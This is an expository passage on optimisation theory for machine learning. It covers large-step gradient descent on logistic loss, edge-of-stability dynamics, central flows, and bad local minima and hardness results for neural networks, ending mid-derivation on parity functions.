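The perceptron is SGD with step size 1 on the loss $\max(0,-w\cdot x)$. This loss is not smooth because it has a corner at zero, so the descent lemma does not apply for any fixed step size. The mistake bound shows that an algorithm can make steady progress without lowering its loss at every step.

### Steps too large for the descent lemma

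With inputs of length at most 1, cross-entropy is smooth with constant $\tfrac14$, so the descent lemma covers steps below 8. Wu, Telgarsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, analysed gradient descent with any constant step. Their theorem describes two phases:

- At first the training loss may oscillate. This phase ends within a number of steps of order $\max(\eta,n)/\gamma^2$.
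- Afterwards the loss falls at every step. After $s$ further steps it is at most of order $\ln^2(\gamma^2\eta s)/(\gamma^2\eta s)$.

A larger step lengthens the first phase and speeds up the second. For a budget of $T$ steps they choose $\eta=\gamma^2T/120$, which ends the oscillation within the first half and gives

$$\hat R(w_T)\le\frac{480\,\ln^2(\gamma^4T^2)}{\gamma^4T^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.1$ and ten million steps, the step size is 833 and the bound is 0.000025. With step size 1, the same theory gives a bound of 0.0013. But the speed-up requires $T\ge120\,n/\gamma^2$, which is 12 million full passes over the data for 1,000 examples.

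The oscillation is necessary for this speed. Wu and colleagues take the two examples $(\gamma,\sqrt{1-\gamma^2})$ and $(\gamma,-\tfrac12\sqrt{1-\gamma^2})$ with $\gamma<0.1$. The first update follows their average, which points away from the second example. If $\eta$ exceeds about 28, this update raises the loss above its starting value of $\ln2$. A run whose loss never rises must therefore use a smaller step size, and its loss is then at least a constant divided by $t$.

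### The split comparator

The usual proof expands the squared distance to a fixed comparator $v$ and pays a penalty proportional to $\eta$ for overshooting. Wu and colleagues cancel the penalty by moving part of the comparator farther out. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of $\hat R$ at $w_t$, and $\bar q_t$ for the average of the wrong-class probabilities $q$ over the examples. Expand the square and split the comparator into $v=v_1+v_2$:

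$$\|w_{t+1}-v\|^2=\|w_t-v\|^2+2\eta\,g_t\cdot(v_1-w_t)+\eta\big(2\,g_t\cdot v_2+\eta\|g_t\|^2\big).$$

Now set $v_2=\frac{\eta}{2\gamma}u$. Separability gives $g_t\cdot u\le-\gamma\bar q_t$, so the first term in the last bracket is at most $-\eta\bar q_t$. The gradient is no longer than $\bar q_t$, which is below 1, so the second term is at most $\eta\bar q_t^2\le\eta\bar q_t$. The bracket is never positive and can be dropped. Convexity bounds what remains:

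$$\|w_{t+1}-v\|^2\le\|w_t-v\|^2+2\eta\big(\hat R(v_1)-\hat R(w_t)\big).$$

Adding this up over $t$ steps from $w_0=0$ gives

$$\frac{\|w_t-v\|^2}{2\eta t}+\frac1t\sum_{k<t}\hat R(w_k)\le\hat R(v_1)+\frac{\|v\|^2}{2\eta t}.$$

Finally, write $A=\gamma^2\eta t$ and choose $v_1=\frac{\ln A}{\gamma}u$. Its loss is at most $1/A$, and the average loss along the run is at most

$$\frac{1+\ln^2A}{A}+\frac{\eta}{4\gamma^2t}.$$

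The second term is what the overshoot now costs. It fades with time, whereas in the usual proof the penalty stays constant.

This bound alone guarantees a loss below $1/\eta$ only after about $\eta^2$ steps. The perceptron argument shortens that to order $\eta$. Each step raises $w_t\cdot u$ by at least $\eta\gamma\bar q_t$, and the inequality above keeps $\|w_t\|$ below roughly $\eta/\gamma$ when $\eta$ is large. The average of $\bar q_t$ is then at most about $1/(\gamma^2t)$, so after order $(\eta+n)/\gamma^2$ steps some $\bar q_t$ is below both $1/(2\eta)$ and $1/(2n)$. When $\bar q_t$ is below $1/(2n)$, the weights classify every example correctly, so the loss is at most $2\bar q_t\le1/\eta$.

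Once $\hat R(w_t)\le1/\eta$, the run is stable. The curvature of the loss is never larger than the loss itself, so the step is short relative to the local curvature and each update lowers the loss. This also lowers the bound on the curvature at the next update.

Two experiments agree with this. The first used four points, $(1,0.2)$ and $(-2,0.2)$ with one label and $(-1,-0.2)$ and $(2,-0.2)$ with the other. The loss fell steadily with step size 4 and oscillated at first with step sizes 8, 16 and 32. The second used 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 8. The loss fell steadily with step size 1/64 and oscillated at first with step sizes 1/16, 1/4 and 1. In both experiments, the larger step sizes reached a lower loss once the oscillations stopped, and the loss was eventually proportional to $1/(\eta t)$.

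### One pass with large steps

The split comparator works equally well when each step uses one fresh example, since the bracket is non-positive for each example separately. Wu and colleagues obtain a bound on the population risk $R$ of streaming SGD. With $A=\gamma^2\eta t$ as before, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, its average over the first $t$ weight vectors is at most

$$\frac{2+2\ln^2A}{A}+\frac{\eta}{2\gamma^2t}+\frac{18\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma t}\,\big(3+2\ln A+\eta\big).$$

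A step size of $\sqrt t$ is far outside the range of the classical theory, but the bound on the risk is still of order $1/\sqrt t$. The bound is smallest for a step size of order $\ln t$. With $\gamma=0.1$, a million examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.03 for $\eta=1$ and 0.61 for $\eta=\sqrt t=1{,}000$, which is only slightly below the risk of 0.69 at zero weights. The theorem therefore covers large steps but doesn't show that they give a lower risk than smaller ones.

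The bound on the error rate holds for any step size. With the same settings, it is 0.0084 for $\eta=1$ and 0.0005 for $\eta=1{,}000$, because SGD with very large steps behaves almost like the perceptron. The improvement is only a logarithmic factor in $t$.

An accelerated rate for one pass faces two obstacles. First, the stable phase relies on every example having a small loss once the average loss is small, but a stream can always include an example that the weights still misclassify. Second, no algorithm can guarantee a population risk below order $1/n$. Suppose an input perpendicular to all others arrives with probability $1/n$. It is absent from a stream of $n$ examples about 37% of the time, and because the data would be separable with either label, no algorithm can then infer its label. SGD with a constant step already comes within a factor of $\ln^2n/\gamma^2$ of this bound.

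*Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* gives a similar bound for several classes and minibatches. It also shows that the weights enter a low-loss region with high probability and return to it after random excursions. The bound on the time until they first enter grows linearly with the step size.

### How long the oscillation lasts

Wu and colleagues suspected that their bound on the oscillating phase could be improved, and several papers from 2026 improve it for full-batch gradient descent. In *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) showed that with two features and a large enough step, the length of the phase does not depend on $\eta$. They conjectured the same for any number of features. In *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*,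 Gong and Li (2026) bounded the length by a power of $\ln\eta$ in any dimension. They also note that there is no oscillation when $\gamma\ge1/\sqrt2$. All inputs then lie within 45 degrees of $u$, so no two are more than 90 degrees apart, and no update lowers any example's score.

Wen, Wen and Teng settled the worst case and disproved the conjecture in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026). For small margins and a fixed number of examples, the longest possible oscillation is of order $(\ln\eta)^k$ with $k=\min(n-2,d-2)$. An example that barely affects the current update can matter again later, and each additional interacting example allows one more logarithmic factor. The result permits steps as large as $\eta=\exp(aT^{1/k})$ for a small constant $a$, with a final loss of order $\exp(-aT^{1/k})/T$.

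The gain is asymptotic. With 100 features and at least as many examples, $k=98$, so $(\ln\eta)^k$ is about $10^{82}$ at $\eta=1{,}000$. The older bound, which is linear in $\eta$, is far more informative in this case.

For any one dataset, the oscillation is nevertheless bounded as $\eta$ grows, as *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* proves for any number of classes. When the weights are divided by $\eta$, a misclassified example contributes its full input to the update and a correctly classified one contributes almost nothing. This approximation improves as $\eta$ grows, so gradient descent behaves like a perceptron that corrects all its mistakes at once and finishes within about $4n/\gamma^2$ steps. A larger $\eta$ then makes the loss as small as desired without extra steps. This is consistent with the lower bound of Wen and colleagues because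 the required step size depends on the dataset, and their hardest dataset changes with $\eta$.

### Steps that adapt to the loss

The loss surface flattens as the loss falls, so it is natural to let the step grow in proportion. Zhang and colleagues study steps of about $\eta/\hat R(w_t)$. For the exponential loss $e^{-w\cdot x}$, this is gradient descent with the constant step $\eta$ on $\ln\hat R$, which is convex and whose gradient is never longer than 1. The split comparator applies again, but now $v_1$ can lie much farther out, at distance $\gamma\eta(t+1)/2$, because $\ln\hat R$ keeps falling linearly in that direction. For both the exponential loss and cross-entropy, the averaged weights satisfy

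$$\hat R(\bar w_t)\le e^{-\gamma^2\eta/4}\quad\text{once}\quad t\ge\frac1{\gamma^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\eta=10{,}000$, a hundred steps guarantee a loss of $10^{-11}$. A smaller target calls for a larger $\eta$ and no more steps.

Zhang and colleagues compare the number of steps that five versions of gradient descent need to reach loss $\varepsilon$. The counts in parentheses are for $\gamma=0.1$, $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and $n=1{,}000$ examples, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factors that the first two bounds hide. Gradient descent with a small constant step size needs about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ steps (100 million), and with a large constant step size it needs $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt\varepsilon)$ (100,000), provided that $\varepsilon$ is below order $1/n$. Small adaptive step sizes reduce this to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ (1,400), and adding momentum to them gives $\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln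 n\,\ln\ln n}\,/\gamma$ (52). Large adaptive step sizes need $1/\gamma^2$ (100). Momentum is the fastest of the five in this example, and large adaptive step sizes are faster only for losses below about $10^{-38}$.

The optimality result also requires a very large number of examples $n$. Any method that moves only along batch gradients may need at least $\min\big(\frac{\ln n}{8\ln2},\frac1{30\gamma^2}\big)$ steps to find a separator, but this bound is of order $1/\gamma^2$ only if $n$ is exponentially large in $1/\gamma^2$. With 1,000 examples, the bound is at most two steps.

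Gradient descent can converge quickly without oscillating. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (Kale, Marion and colleagues, 2026) gives a schedule of growing steps, fixed in advance, that keeps the loss below $1/\eta_t$, so the loss never rises. The schedule uses $\gamma$, which is rarely known. Its growth implies a loss of roughly $\exp\big(-(1.5\,\gamma^2t)^{1/3}\big)$, up to logarithmic factors in the size of the steps, which falls more slowly than a true exponential but faster than any power of $t$. The paper also proves near-exponential convergence for SGD whose steps adapt to the loss observed on each draw. That result is about the loss on stored data, so the floor of order $1/n$ on the population risk still applies to a single pass.

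### A small penalty brings the minimum back

Adding $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ to the loss gives it a unique finite minimiser and a condition number $\kappa$ of order $1/\lambda$. Gradient descent with small steps then takes about $\kappa\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ iterations to reach error $\varepsilon$. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) shows that on separable data, gradient descent with a constant step size of order $1/\sqrt\lambda$ takes only about $\sqrt\kappa\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which matches Nesterov's momentum. With step size $\eta$, the loss oscillates for order $\eta$ steps, after which the error shrinks by a factor $e^{-\lambda\eta}$ per step. For fixed $\varepsilon$, the total is of order $\eta+1/(\lambda\eta)$, which is smallest at $\eta=1/\sqrt\lambda$. With $\lambda=10^{-6}$, the number of steps drops from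 the order of a million to the order of a thousand.

This rate requires $\lambda$ to be at most of order $\gamma^2/n^2$, a weaker penalty than those that usually give the best predictions. For larger penalties, the proven bound on the oscillation is only of order $\eta^2$, which leads to $\lambda^{-2/3}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. Runs whose objective never rises can need about $1/\lambda$ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

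Arbitrarily large steps no longer work, because the loss has positive curvature at a finite minimiser. Under additional assumptions on the data, gradient descent diverges from almost every starting point once the step exceeds the order of $1/(\lambda\ln(1/\lambda))$. According to Gong and Li, Meng and colleagues found that large steps can also make gradient descent cycle forever on some non-separable datasets.

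### Two-layer networks

The maximum-margin result extends to some networks in a weaker form. As Vardi explains, it covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$, such as those that use $\max(0,\cdot)$ and have no bias terms or skip connections. If training with infinitely small steps reaches a sufficiently low loss, the loss then goes to zero and the weights converge in direction. The limit satisfies the first-order conditions for the problem of finding the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. However, the limit may not be even a local optimum of that problem, and the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches the low loss.

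Wu and colleagues carry their large-step analysis over to a two-layer network by making it so wide that it behaves almost like a linear predictor around its random starting weights, the neural tangent kernel regime. Only the first layer is trained, and the data must be separable by the features of that linear approximation. The required width is at least

$$m\ge\left(\frac{30\,B^{1/3}+10\ln^{1/4}(n/\delta)}{\gamma}\right)^{6},$$

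where $B$ is the largest distance the weights can travel and grows in proportion to $\eta/\gamma$ when the step is large. With $\gamma=0.1$, 1,000 examples, 10,000 steps of size 1 and $\delta=0.05$, this is more than $10^{20}$ neurons. A step proportional to $T$, which gives the $1/T^2$ rate, makes the width grow like $T^2$.

*Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks* (2024) removes the need for extreme width for some activation functions. Training again has an oscillating phase followed by a monotone one, and the margin relative to the size of the weights improves in the long run. The results on the monotone phase hold for general data. For separable data, the paper gives an accelerated rate of order $1/t^2$ up to logarithms.

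Zhang and colleagues obtain the strongest rate, for the network $f(x)=\frac1m\sum_ja_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$ of any width $m$. Here $\sigma(z)=\max(z,\alpha z)$ with $0<\alpha<1$ is the leaky ReLU, the signs $a_j=\pm1$ are fixed, and the trained weights $w_j$ start at zero. With large adaptive steps, the lowest loss within the first $1/(\alpha\gamma^2)$ steps is at most $e^{-\alpha^2\gamma^2\eta/4}$. For $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the bound holds after 200 steps.

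The loss of this network is not convex in the weights, but the proof needs the tangent inequality only between the current weights and a comparator in the separating direction, where it follows from two properties of the leaky ReLU. First, the slope is never below $\alpha$, so for any weights, moving every $w_j$ along $a_ju$ improves the score of every example at a rate of at least $\alpha\gamma$. Second, scaling all the weights by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, so the inner product of the weights with the gradient of the output equals the output. The first property fails for an ordinary ReLU, whose slope is zero on negative inputs. The theorem also requires the data to be linearly separable, so a linear predictor could fit them just as well.

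## Why the convex argument fails for deep networks

The proof for the leaky ReLU network worked because the tangent inequality still held in the separating direction. For deep networks in general it fails, and two weights are enough to see why. Take a network with two layers, one weight in each, and a stream in which every input is 1 and every target is 1. The output is $ab$ and the loss is

$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2 .$$

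A linear predictor with one weight would have the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, a parabola. Replacing $w$ with the product $ab$ gives the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, which is not convex because the points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both have zero loss, but their midpoint, the origin, has loss $\tfrac12$. With the residual $r=ab-1$, the gradient is $r\,(b,a)$, which vanishes wherever $ab=1$ and also at the origin. The origin is a saddle, because the loss falls along $(1,1)$ and rises along $(1,-1)$.

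### The premises, tested on two weights

**The negative gradient need not point toward the optimum.** The convex proof requires the inner product $g\cdot(w-w^*)$ to be at least as large as the loss gap. At $(-0.5,-0.5)$ with $w^*=(1,1)$, the gap is 0.28 and the inner product is $-1.1$, so the step moves away from $w^*$. Taking the nearer minimum $(-1,-1)$ as $w^*$ fixes this case, but neither minimum works at $(0.1,-0.1)$, where the gap is 0.51 and the inner product is 0.02 for both. With small steps, gradient descent from any point on the line $b=-a$ converges to the origin, where the loss is $\tfrac12$. From a point slightly off that line it escapes, but slowly, because near the origin the component along $(1,1)$ grows by a factor of only $1+\eta$ per step. With $\eta=0.1$, a deviation of one millionth needs about 145 steps to reach order 1.

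The proof also used convexity to bound the risk of the averaged iterate. The weights $(10,0.1)$ and $(0.1,10)$ both fit perfectly, but their average $(5.05,5.05)$ has a loss of about 300. Outputting a random iterate instead of the average avoids this problem.

**No single smoothness constant exists.** At a minimum $(a,b)$, the curvature across the valley is $a^2+b^2$, so the largest stable step is 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0.02 at $(10,0.1)$, although the two networks compute the same function. Away from the minima the curvature can be even larger. From $(10,10)$, a step size of 0.03 takes the weights to $(-19.7,-19.7)$ and then to $(209,209)$, and the run diverges. For a linear predictor with squared loss, the curvature is the same for all weights.

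Depth makes this worse. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2020) computes the curvature for a chain of $m$ layers with one weight each. With the loss scaled as above, the curvature at a minimum is $\sum_j 1/w_j^2$, and its smallest value is $m$, reached when all the weights have equal size. A chain of ten layers therefore has no minimum that is stable for steps above 0.2. For general $L$-layer networks with smooth activations, *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) bounds the local smoothness by a polynomial of degree $2L-2$ in the size of the weights, which is degree 2 for the two-layer example above.

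**The minimisers do not form a convex set, and there may be none.** The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set. Here they form the two branches of a hyperbola, which extend to infinity. The distance $D$ in the convex bound then depends on which minimiser the run approaches, which nobody knows in advance.

Even with squared loss, a network may have no weights that minimize the loss. Suppose the target is $x/\cosh^2x$, the inputs cover an interval, and the network has two tanh neurons without biases. The network $100\tanh(1.01x)-100\tanh(x)$ is within 0.004 of the target everywhere. Replacing 100 and 1.01 by 1,000 and 1.001 reduces the error about tenfold, and continuing this pattern brings it as close to zero as desired. No finite weights reproduce the target exactly, so the loss can approach zero only if the weights diverge. A linear predictor also has no minimizing weights with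 cross-entropy on separable data, but it always has them with squared loss.

**Gradients have no bound.** The gradient's length is $|r|\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which grows like the cube of the weights. For smooth convex losses, the proof can avoid assuming bounded gradients because the squared gradient is at most $2L$ times the loss. In the example it is $2(a^2+b^2)$ times the loss, so the constant again depends on the weights. Cross-entropy has bounded gradients for linear predictors with bounded inputs, but not for deep networks. On the loss $\ln(1+e^{-ab})$, the gradient at $(-10,10)$ has length about 14, and the length grows in proportion to the weights.

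The premise of fresh, independent examples survives, so streaming SGD remains a noisy descent on the population risk.

### The two parts of the Hessian

All of these failures come from one term that linear predictors lack. Let $f(x;w)$ be the output of any network. Differentiating the loss twice gives

$$\nabla^2\ell=\ell''\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\mathsf T}+\ell'\,\nabla^2 f ,$$

where the primes denote derivatives in the output. The first part, the Gauss–Newton term, is never negative along any direction if the loss is convex in the output. For squared loss, $\ell'$ is the residual, so the second part is the curvature of the network's output weighted by its error. A linear predictor has $\nabla^2f=0$. In the example,

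$$\nabla^2L=\begin{pmatrix}b^2&ab\\ab&a^2\end{pmatrix}+r\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

At a perfect fit, $r=0$ and only the first matrix remains, but the loss is not convex even near a minimum. The determinant of the Hessian is $(1-ab)(3ab-1)$, which is negative when $ab>1$. At $(1.1,1.1)$, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2.63 and $-0.21$. Points with negative curvature lie arbitrarily close to every minimum because the curve of minima, $ab=1$, bends.

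*Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) describes the general case for squared loss. If a network with $p$ weights can fit $q$ target values exactly, and the gradients of its $q$ outputs are linearly independent at every exact fit, then the exact fits form a smooth surface of dimension $p-q$. With a million weights and ten thousand targets, the surface has 990,000 dimensions, and the loss curves upward in only the remaining 10,000.

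Noise in the targets prevents a perfect fit. But if the network's output equals the mean target for every input, the residuals average to zero at each input, so the second part of the Hessian disappears for the population risk, though not for the loss on a single example.

### A step too large for the valley

In the example we can follow exactly what happens when the step exceeds the descent lemma's limit, 2 divided by the curvature. One step of gradient descent changes $a$ to $a-\eta rb$ and $b$ to $b-\eta ra$. Squaring and subtracting shows how the imbalance $a^2-b^2$ changes:

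$$a_{t+1}^2-b_{t+1}^2=(1-\eta^2r_t^2)\,(a_t^2-b_t^2).$$

With infinitely small steps, the imbalance never changes, so the starting point determines which minimum the run reaches. With finite steps, each step where the residual is nonzero and below $1/\eta$ in size makes the weights more balanced. More balanced minima are flatter, since the curvature at a minimum with imbalance $\Delta$ is $\sqrt{\Delta^2+4}$.

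Gradient descent starts at $(3,0.4)$ with $\eta=0.25$, which gives a stability limit $2/\eta$ of 8. Infinitely small steps would lead to a minimum with curvature 9.06, which is unstable at this step size. The residual starts at 0.2 and flips sign at every step while growing, to $-0.26$, $0.32$ and then $-0.40$. After nine steps it has reached $-0.87$, and the loss has risen from 0.02 to 0.38. By then the oscillation has moved the weights to a part of the valley flat enough for the residual to shrink. The weights settle near $(2.56,0.39)$, where the loss is zero and the curvature is 6.7, so the run converges even though its step size is too large for the descent lemma to apply.

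The plots of Mulayoff and Michaeli show the same drift. A run that starts next to a sharp minimum moves along the valley until it reaches a flat enough point. Above $\eta=1$, the limit for the flattest minima $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, no minimum is flat enough. With $\eta=1.1$, gradient descent started near $(1,1)$ eventually alternates forever between about $(1.12,1.12)$ and $(0.81,0.81)$.

MacDonald and Vidal prove that this pattern holds generally for squared loss near a set of flattest minima, under assumptions that products of weight matrices satisfy. When the step size is below the limit at the flattest minima, gradient descent first oscillates and then converges exponentially to a somewhat sharper minimum. Exactly at the limit, it converges at a polynomial rate. Slightly above the limit, it converges to an orbit of period two. These theorems cover only starting points near the flattest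 minima.

### The edge of stability

Practical networks are beyond the descent lemma's limit for much of their training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below $2/\eta$, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it reached $2/\eta$, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction and the loss spiked. The sharpness then stayed at or just above $2/\eta$, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods, a regime they named the edge of stability. On a quadratic function, gradient descent would diverge with the sharpness above $2/\eta$.

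"Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability" shows that the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian, tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2 divided by the step size, then stays near that limit. This happened in fully connected and convolutional networks on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, in standard image networks on the full dataset, and in a transformer trained on text. When the step size was cut from $2/200$ to $2/300$ partway through a run, the sharpness immediately rose again and stopped near the new limit, so the step size seems to limit the sharpness.

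The descent lemma holds throughout training if the steps are small enough to stay within the limit, but such small steps can make training much slower. For a VGG image network, the sharpness along the path of infinitely small steps rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A step size that is stable for the whole run must therefore be below 0.0009, and training to 99% accuracy then takes at least 16,622 steps, about fifty times the 329 it took with $\eta=0.16$. A convergence proof that requires the loss to fall at every step covers only the slower run.

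The edge of stability is a stronger objection than the lack of a global bound on curvature. A proof can often use a bound on the curvature along the training path instead, but at the edge of stability that curvature is too large for the step size.

The two-weight example shows only half of this behaviour. Its oscillations flatten the valley, but nothing makes the valley sharper again, so gradient descent converges after one episode. It also stops at a sharpness of 6.7, well below the limit of $2/\eta = 8$, whereas networks typically finish just under the limit. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function that reproduces this small final gap and proves why it arises for starting points in a large local region.

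### Central flows

Why do the oscillations reduce the sharpness in a general network? Suppose the weights oscillate around a centre $\bar w$ along the steepest direction $u$, with current displacement $x$. Let $S$ be the sharpness as a function of the weights. Expanding the gradient one order further than the usual quadratic approximation gives

$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+x\,S(\bar w)\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\bar w).$$

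The middle term drives the oscillation and changes sign with $x$. The last term has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so every step also moves the weights toward lower sharpness. This effect is negligible while the oscillation is small, but it pulls the sharpness back below the limit when the oscillation is large. Damian and colleagues found this mechanism and call it self-stabilization. Balancing in the two-weight example is a case of it.

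Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, average the expansion over time. The displacement averages to zero and its square to some variance $\sigma^2$, which leaves a smooth path:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\Big[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\Big].$$

The value of $\sigma^2$ follows from the observation that the sharpness stays at $2/\eta$, which requires $\sigma^2=2\,\nabla S\cdot(-\nabla L)/\|\nabla S\|^2$. The path is then that of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, but without the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. When several directions oscillate, a covariance matrix replaces $\sigma^2$.

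In experiments on several architectures, the central flow closely predicted the actual weights and the size of their oscillations. It also explains the erratic loss curve. The loss along the flow never rises, but the average loss of the actual run is higher by $\sigma^2/\eta$ because the weights oscillate across the valley.

None of this guarantees convergence yet. Cohen and colleagues derive the flow informally and find that it is less accurate for very large steps, and more often inaccurate with cross-entropy than with squared loss. The loss never rises along the flow, but it can stop falling before the gradient reaches zero, because the flow stops if the whole gradient points in the direction that raises the sharpness. The theory also doesn't explain why the sharpness rises in the first place.

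*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) gives a firmer derivation of the central flow. It splits the loss into a steep valley $g$ and a weak slope $\varepsilon h$ along the valley floor. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the dynamics separate into three timescales. The weights flip sides at every step, cycles of self-stabilization take on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$ steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$ these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The central flow is the limit on the slowest scale. The expansion is formal, without a proof of convergence, and Berthier notes artificial examples in which the sharpness does not stay below the stability limit and the prediction fails.

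Other models keep more of the detail. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the size of the oscillation its own equation, so it also reproduces the overshoot of the sharpness when a run first reaches the edge. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, start from a function of two successive weight vectors,

$$L(w)+L(w')-\frac{1}{2\eta}\|w-w'\|^2 .$$

The function's stationary points are exactly the fixed points of gradient descent and the pairs of points between which it alternates, such as the pair found above for $\eta=1.1$. They derive the central flow from this function, as well as rod flow, a model that averages only over the fastest timescale. They extend both flows to momentum and Adam.

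Streaming SGD is noisier than any of these models. Cohen and colleagues' 2021 experiments showed that with small batches the sharpness need not settle at a fixed value. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives equations for the mean and spread of the weights under SGD and finds that batch noise moves the edge below $2/\eta$. *SGD with Large Learning Rates* (2026) proves convergence with large steps for linear classifiers and for certain two-layer networks.

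The largest measurements come from language models. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs, with models of 43 to 787 million weights. From each checkpoint, they simulated further training on a quadratic approximation of the loss. Negative curvature was always present, so the simulated training diverged at any step size, while the real run stayed stable. After warm-up, however, the most negative curvature was at most a tenth as large in magnitude as the most positive.

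Cai and colleagues then cancelled the negative curvature and varied the step size. At many checkpoints, the simulation was stable at the actual step size but diverged at a slightly larger one, so the run was at the edge of stability. Training was no longer at the edge after a sufficiently large cut in the step size, or when batches were small. For their smallest model on one dataset, training spent more of the run at the edge with batches of 512 and 1,024 sequences than with 256. The descent lemma may therefore still apply to some stochastic runs, but it fails for much of large-batch pretraining.

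### Bad local minima

In the two-weight example, gradient descent can get stuck only at the saddle. Networks with nonlinear activations can also have local minima well above the lowest loss. Here is a small one. The inputs $-1$, $0$ and $1$ are equally likely, with targets $1$, $0$ and $1$. Two ReLU neurons fit them exactly, as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. Now consider

$$\tfrac16\max(0,x+2)+\tfrac16\max(0,-x+2).$$

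Both neurons are active on all three inputs, so the output is $\tfrac23$ on each and the loss is $\tfrac19$. Both stay active after any small change in the weights, so the network still computes a straight line on these inputs. The best straight line is the constant $\tfrac23$, so no nearby weights give a lower loss. The gradients on single examples are not zero, so SGD fluctuates around this point, and with small steps it may stay nearby for a very long time. Adding neurons that are also active on every input does not help.

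Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) prove in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* that networks with one hidden layer of ReLU-like neurons have infinitely many bad local minima for almost all practical datasets. They also construct a bad local minimum for smooth activations such as tanh. Only deep linear networks, such as the product $ab$, generally have no bad local minima.

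A neural network's loss can have local minima above zero even when the data are simple and a perfect fit exists. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies networks of the form $\sum_{i=1}^k\max(0,w_i\cdot x)$ with Gaussian inputs. The targets come from a network of the same form, with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. The paper gives a computer-assisted proof that such minima exist for $6\le k\le20$. In its experiments, training often ended in one, and did so more often as $k$ grew. An unlimited stream of examples does not remove these minima, because the loss is already an average over the whole Gaussian distribution.

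Safran and Shamir found far fewer bad minima when the learner had a few more neurons than the target network. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves part of this for several infinite families of bad minima. Adding one neuron turns the minima in one family into saddles, and adding two does this for all the families the paper describes.

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) shows that, for a class of much larger, over-parameterised networks with piecewise linear activations, the weights with loss at or below any given level form one connected region. The loss surface therefore has no bad valleys. This is compatible with the theorem of Yun and colleagues, since a local minimum can lie on a flat plateau that has a way down somewhere along it. But gradient descent has no gradient to follow across the plateau.

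### Targets that gradients cannot find

Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the global minimum of a neural network's training loss, so bad local minima are not only a weakness of gradient descent. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three hard-threshold neurons, two of them in the hidden layer, has weights that classify a given set of examples correctly. For a single threshold neuron, linear programming answers the same question efficiently. Manurangsi and Reichman proved in 2018 that fitting even a single ReLU neuron under squared loss is NP-hard.

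These theorems concern finding the weights of a given small network. Users mostly want good predictions, which a different model could provide, but there is a hardness result for this easier goal too. Klivans and Sherstov showed in 2006 that if certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can learn intersections of many half-spaces under worst-case input distributions, whatever form its predictor takes. Small networks with one hidden layer can represent these intersections.

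Gradient methods have a further limitation, which parity functions make visible. Let the input be $d$ independent fair signs, $x_i=\pm1$, and let the target be the product of the signs in some unknown subset $A$, written $\chi_A(x)$. With squared loss, the gradient of the population risk is

$$\mathbb E[f\,\nabla f]-\mathbb E[\chi_A\,\nabla f].$$

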